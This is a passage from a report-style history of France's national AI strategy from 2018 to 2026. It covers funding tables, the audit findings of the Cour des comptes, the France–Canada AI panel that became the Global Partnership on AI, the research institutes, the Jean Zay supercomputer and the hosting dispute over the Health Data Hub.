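| **Total** | **1,023** | **665** | **358** |

The state was paying 65% of the billion, and €358 million had to come from others. Some of that was also public money, as the European Commission was to contribute €80 million towards a later, much larger computer. That contribution and Facebook's gift make up almost all of the €83 million in the computing row. Companies were expected to match the state's spending on joint research. The institutes' partners could not have made final commitments, because the jury had not yet chosen the institutes.

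The state provides €100 million of the 3IA institutes' €300 million in the text of the plan, but €200 million in the table. If the text and the table's other rows are correct, the state's share of the whole plan falls to €565 million and the other funders' share rises to €458 million, or 45%. The table may include money from universities and public research bodies in state funding, while the text treats it as co-financing. The ministries did not explain the difference.

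The cooperation row is also odd, because the only sum the plan gives for work with Germany is €3 million a year. The row probably includes the €100 million promised to the ANR for AI projects, which has no row of its own.

These distinctions affect how much of Macron's €1.5 billion of public money remained for other uses, such as industry, defence and public services. Subtracting the advertised sum of about €1 billion leaves €477 million, while subtracting only the state's €665 million leaves €835 million.

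### The International Panel on Artificial Intelligence

On 7 June 2018, France and Canada took up Macron's idea of a world panel of AI experts. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* called for an international study group of government experts, joined by specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group was to work independently, with a small permanent staff, and study both the technology and its consequences. A task force would report by the end of the year on how to set it up. Vidal signed for France and Navdeep Bains, the innovation minister, for Canada.

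Mahjoubi then represented France at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal on 6 December. *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), puts the attendance at about 150, all selected by G7 partners. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, welcomed Mahjoubi, announced that the two countries had agreed to create the panel, and invited the other G7 members, the OECD and the UN to join the work on it. Most of his speech, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *PM Trudeau announces investment in AI to create over 16,000 jobs*, was about a $230 million investment in Canadian industry.

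In a later release, the Gouvernement du Canada mistakenly names Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, as the French minister who made the December announcement. McIntyre (2018) named Mahjoubi in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI*, published the day after the conference.

The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada named the group the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). The panel was to look at AI from six angles: scientific and technical advances, economic change, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Possible topics included access to data, privacy, the future of work, and law and justice. The panel would share information through working groups, follow the work of other international bodies and look for gaps.

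The mandate gave the panel no power to make rules, inspect companies or demand information from them. The UN's climate panel also lacks these powers, but it assesses the science in regular cycles, whereas IPAI was to produce reports "at the request of its members". Governments could therefore avoid an awkward subject by not asking about it. The mandate also omitted the June statement's requirement that the experts work independently. The panel's work would be harder than the climate panel's in one respect, because private companies hold much of the evidence about AI systems.

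Mahjoubi's reasons for the panel survive mainly in the preface he had signed with Vidal a week earlier. They wrote that several models of digital society were possible, that they wanted progress to serve people and the planet, and that France would promote these values in the world debate. Mahjoubi had made the same case for data protection in the spring, and here he applied it to international policy. Rickwood (2019), in *Ethical AI Initiatives from Canadian Business, Government, Concerned Individuals*, reports that in Montreal Mahjoubi suggested the ethics of autonomous weapons as a subject, while noting that international talks on them were already under way. In 2017 he had said the French public should debate the same subject.

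Rickwood also reports that he said the panel would include G7 and EU members and that China would be invited. McIntyre reports more cautiously that some G7 and EU members had shown interest. Rickwood doubted that the plan was clear enough, since nobody knew exactly who would join or what they would discuss, and a leading AI power might stay away.

Inviting China made sense for a discussion of weapons, which would achieve little without the main military powers, but less sense for a panel founded on human rights and meant to promote a particular model of digital society. A smaller group of democracies could agree more easily on values but would have less influence over how the rest of the world used AI. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand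 and the European Union as having expressed interest by May 2019, but does not list the United States or China.

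## What became of the strategy, 2019 to 2026

Mahjoubi left the government in March 2019, a year after Macron announced the strategy, and Cédric O took over the digital portfolio. The strategy's main lines did not change. Six months later the national coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, told parliament's science office (OPECST) that ministries were still following Macron's four priorities, now regrouped under talent, the spread of AI, and ethics (OPECST, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

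Pailhès said this continuity had been one of his first aims. He wanted ministries to carry out the policy whatever happened in ministers' private offices or on the political calendar. Teams of five to ten people worked on each of five fields (research, the economy, health, defence and public services), and he tracked about sixty actions in a spreadsheet. He also looked after "orphan" subjects that belonged to no ministry, especially ethics. Neither he nor Villani, who questioned him at length, mentioned Mahjoubi.

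The main addition under O was the economic part of the strategy, which he and Le Maire presented in July 2019. It focused on algorithms and components for industrial systems, and on software and integration, rather than competing with the big American cloud platforms. Pailhès admitted in September that the government still had no major tool for spreading AI through the economy.

The strategy's coordinator left in November 2019. In March 2020 the government moved the post from the state's digital directorate to the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE) in the economy ministry. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, attributes the move to the growing importance of industry and of AI's spread through the economy. Industry nevertheless received far less money than planned.

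### How much of the €1.5 billion was new

Pailhès told OPECST that the €1.5 billion was the additional funding linked to the strategy. But according to the Cour des comptes, the state paid for the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mostly by moving money within ministries' budgets and drawing on existing funds, such as the investment programme and the innovation fund. This let ministers make announcements and start quickly without creating new schemes.

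The Cour's finding rules out reading the €1.5 billion as a sum on top of existing state spending, but AI may still have gained from it. If a ministry moves €10 million from another programme into AI research, funding for AI research rises even though total spending doesn't. Some of the €1.5 billion was probably not specific to AI. Pailhès himself said that many users of the Health Data Hub would apply ordinary statistics. The armed forces ministry ran the defence part separately, under its own multi-year budget law.

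Nobody can now calculate the additional share, because the administrations in charge did not keep rigorous accounts of what they planned, committed and spent. They had great difficulty reconstructing the figures for the auditors, who call the following amounts approximate. "Committed" money is money the state had promised to a recipient, whether or not it had paid.

| Part of the strategy, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) | Difference (€ million) |
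|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI research | 445 | 588 | +143 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 | −44 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | +50 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 | −276 |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 | −128 |
| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** | **−255** |

The research plan of November 2018 put the state's share at €665 million, a figure Pailhès repeated. The planned sums for research and higher education in the table add up to only €573 million. The plan counted €100 million of innovation challenges as research, while the Cour counts them under the economy, which would explain the gap almost exactly. In September 2019 Pailhès still hoped to raise the private partners' share, for which the Cour could not establish a reliable figure.

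The government gave a more flattering account in February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) puts investment in research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion, and credits the strategy with making France an AI champion. The planned budgets for the strategy's two phases, including €1,055 million for the second phase from 2023 to 2025, add up to €2,582 million, close to the government's total. But even by June 2025, commitments had reached only about €2.1 billion, and the state had paid out just €289 million of the second phase. If the government reached its total by adding the two budgets, it counted planned money as invested. It may have counted differently, since on a wider definition its France 2030 investment plan alone had committed €3.4 billion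 to AI by the end of 2024.

In a written question to the digital minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Antoine Valentin contrasted the €109 billion of investment announced around the summit with the Cour's findings on the strategy's results. That sum is private money, mostly for data centres and computing, and should not be counted as state spending.

### Research, training and business

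The Cour des comptes examined the strategy twice. Its first report, in April 2023, evaluated research and higher education while the programme was still running (SCAI, *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy*, 2023). The second, in November 2025, covered both phases and every part of the strategy. The auditors investigated about twenty bodies and interviewed about fifty people between March and May 2025, then sent their provisional findings to the administrations for written comment and held hearings in September. Only the research part has had a full evaluation, so the verdicts on business and public services are based on less evidence.

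In 2023 the auditors concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind, but they criticised how the strategy was managed. Officials had gradually stopped following their indicators and had not replaced them. More than twenty organisations were directly involved in running the first phase, and their roles were not always defined. The Cour made seven recommendations. By its own count in 2025, the government had carried out four, including shared objectives and a clearer status for the research centres, and had partly carried out two, on a single budget document and a common map of AI courses. It had not acted on the seventh, which was to plan for the AI-trained teachers and researchers the country would need.

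The state met its target of 190 research chairs. The four 3IA institutes have 150, and the state funded 43 more elsewhere. INRIA estimates that in four years the institutes and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers and financed nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

Only 8% of the institutes' chairs, about twelve people, are international, although Macron had presented the chairs as a way to attract researchers from abroad. Pailhès gave a likely reason in 2019. Each chair was worth between €250,000 and €1 million, while the biggest names in the United States and Canada could expect €5 million to €20 million. The Cour adds that some of those involved blamed uncompetitive salaries and a lack of help with settling in France. This result follows fairly directly from the government's decision in 2018 to leave out the general pay rise that Villani had wanted.

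The way the state set up the institutes also held them back. An international jury chose them in April 2019, but they signed their agreements only in the summer of 2020 and didn't really start until 2021. The Cour thinks the jury gave too much weight to the proposals and too little to the strength of the institutions behind them, which may be why it turned down Paris-Saclay, one of France's leading centres. The funding lasted four years, which the Cour considered too short. By 2023 the issue had come up in parliament, where Pradal, in *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, asked the research minister about the future of the Nice institute.

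The government responded with a new label, "IA Clusters", for nine centres, including all four institutes and, this time, Paris-Saclay. It announced the scheme in November 2021 and committed the first money three years later, after cutting the budget from €450 million to €360 million and the term from seven years to five. Bridging funds kept the institutes going in the meantime. Companies are contributing more than the required 20% at eight of the nine centres, so there is clearly demand for the formula. Facebook and Huawei are among the contributors, which again raises the question a member of the public put to Villani in 2018 about helping foreign giants.

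The supercomputer, named Jean Zay, opened at Saclay in 2019 with a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations a second. Summit, an American machine of the time, had 200. GENCI and its partners raised Jean Zay's capacity to 37 petaflops by June 2022, and at each extension researchers asked for more computing time than was available. The machine is free for open research, and the Cour counts it among the clear successes of the first phase.

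Training went much worse. Macron had promised to double higher education capacity in AI, and the state planned €128 million for it but committed none. Pailhès told OPECST that the number of AI master's degrees had risen from about 18 in 2015 to 35 in 2018, but most of that rise came before the strategy could have had any effect. He could not say how many students there were. Villani said at the end of the hearing that the government tracked money and institutions well but people badly. The second phase has €200 million for training in AI skills, and the nine centres aim to train more than 100,000 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023.

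Companies have also been slow to adopt AI. In a dozen "AI challenges", the state paid start-ups to solve problems set by companies and public bodies, but a DGE evaluation found that those organisations adopted the result in only about one case in ten. The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, yet the only scheme aimed directly at getting companies to adopt it received €10 million, or 1% of the budget.

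The Cour also cites France's rise from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. Research capacity does not change that fast, so the rise is probably due more to recent companies and investment, or to the index's method, than to decisions made in 2018. France's position in research, training and infrastructure in a Stanford ranking is a better measure. It rose from fifth in 2021 to third in 2023, but nobody has compared this result with what French laboratories would have achieved without the strategy.

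### The Health Data Hub and its American host

The hub became a public body in July 2019. That September, Pailhès assured OPECST that the state would control the hub's hosting infrastructure and all access to it. In April 2020 the state opened the platform early because of the Covid-19 epidemic, with the data hosted on the cloud of Microsoft, an American company.

A company subject to American law now held health data on French patients. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the European Union, but said it could not entirely rule out a request for access from American intelligence services. It required special precautions under the CNIL's supervision. The government promised to move the hub to a European host within two years but did not do so.

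The dispute also delayed the hub's copy of the main national health databases, which would have made the hub the single point of access that Buzyn's experts had planned. In January 2022 the state gave up asking the CNIL to authorise the copy because it expected a refusal. The national health insurance fund therefore has to supply the data, without extra staff or money, and each project also needs approval from the CNIL and a scientific and ethics committee. The process can take more than six months. In July 2025 the government announced a tender for European hosting of the copy, to open in the summer of 2026.

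The decisions of 2018 partly explain this, because ministers had chosen a single national platform and a dispute over one hosting contract could hold up everything. The shortage of European alternatives was an older problem. Pailhès said in 2019 that the French host OVH was a twentieth of the size of Amazon's cloud and did not offer the same level of AI services as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Mahjoubi's successors were responsible for the later broken promise.

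The case also tests Mahjoubi and Villani's 2018 argument that strong protection creates the trust people need before they share data. Doubts about protection did stop the sharing, which partly supports their argument. But strict rules did not create trust on their own, and case-by-case approval has slowed even researchers whom nobody distrusts. The Cour complains that officials argued about where to store the data without ever weighing the public health benefits against the actual risks, or comparing the hub with equally sensitive data on foreign clouds.

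### Shared company data and AI in public services

Mahjoubi's appeal to companies to pool their data had the least visible effect. By September 2019 the DGE was running the promised funded call, which gave priority to Villani's four sectors. A call for data-sharing platforms in three to six sectors had already been due by the end of 2017, according to a timeline by the Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne (2022). The Cour's table of the main first-phase schemes omits pooling between companies, and in 2025 the auditors still listed access to data among five critical challenges that the strategy had neglected. One plausible cause is the 2018 decision to rely on volunteers rather than adopt the power to compel that Villani had proposed, but no evaluation has tested this.

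The state did more with AI in its own services and spent more than planned. The Cour counted 25 projects that the Lab IA had helped. A separate fund for public service reform backed another 46 at a cost of about €80 million. One was meant to reduce errors in sending out traffic fines, and another to hide people's identities in court rulings. A third detected fake online reviews, which could have misled the restaurant inspectors in Mahjoubi's first group of projects.

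The Cour found these projects interesting but isolated, with very little effect on how the state works. That outcome goes back to 2018, when ministers chose short experiments and a lab of a few people, but later governments had years to expand the effort and did not make it a priority in the second phase. In February 2025 ministries began writing plans for using AI, which they were to present in June, but the plans had too little content to present. The state's digital directorate estimates that giving all public employees proper AI tools and using the ministries' most mature systems more widely would cost about €100 million a year from 2026. The budget did not include this money when the Cour reported.

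In a report for three state inspectorates, Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) estimate that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI on their own initiative, outside any rules.

### Certification, ethics and the Global Partnership on AI

The certification challenge, directly linked to the 2018 strategy, produced usable results. Its main project, Confiance.ai, put more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI online, at various stages of readiness, and published a white paper on critical systems in 2022. A second part dealt with the safety of self-driving vehicles, and a third brought French companies into the bodies that write European and international AI standards. But the challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and proper tracking of the money and results ended. The companion challenge on medical diagnosis financed 17 projects with mixed results,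 and several were still unfinished in June 2025.

INRIA also worked with PEReN, a government unit that analyses how online platforms behave so that the responsible authorities can regulate them. This is close to the approach Mahjoubi had described to the Senate in 2017, although the Cour does not connect it with him.

The national ethics committee took longer to set up. In September 2019 Pailhès was preparing an eighteen-month pilot within the existing committee for medicine and the life sciences, to work on self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and conversational agents. He chose a pilot because each subject involved such different people. On one day he had attended a morning seminar with carmakers and an afternoon one on medical devices, and the participants were entirely different. A permanent committee on digital ethics followed in 2024. The armed forces ministry had set up its own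 expert ethics committee in January 2020. In April 2021 that committee gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, a question Mahjoubi had wanted the public to debate.

At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, France and Canada won enough support to create the planned International Panel on Artificial Intelligence as the Global Partnership on AI, with help from the OECD. Pailhès still called it the climate panel of AI and promised independent expertise. Its work has covered trustworthy AI, employment, data governance, and innovation and commercialisation. Human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity each had a heading in the 2018 mandate but no longer do.

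The partnership began working with the OECD in 2023, on France's initiative, and the Cour regards their collaboration as one of the main forums for international AI governance. Of all the measures from Mahjoubi's time, the partnership followed most clearly from a decision made in 2018, but it has not led governments to agree on a single model of digital society. About sixty countries adopted the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The summit produced a separate declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI, the subject Mahjoubi had suggested for the panel in Montreal.
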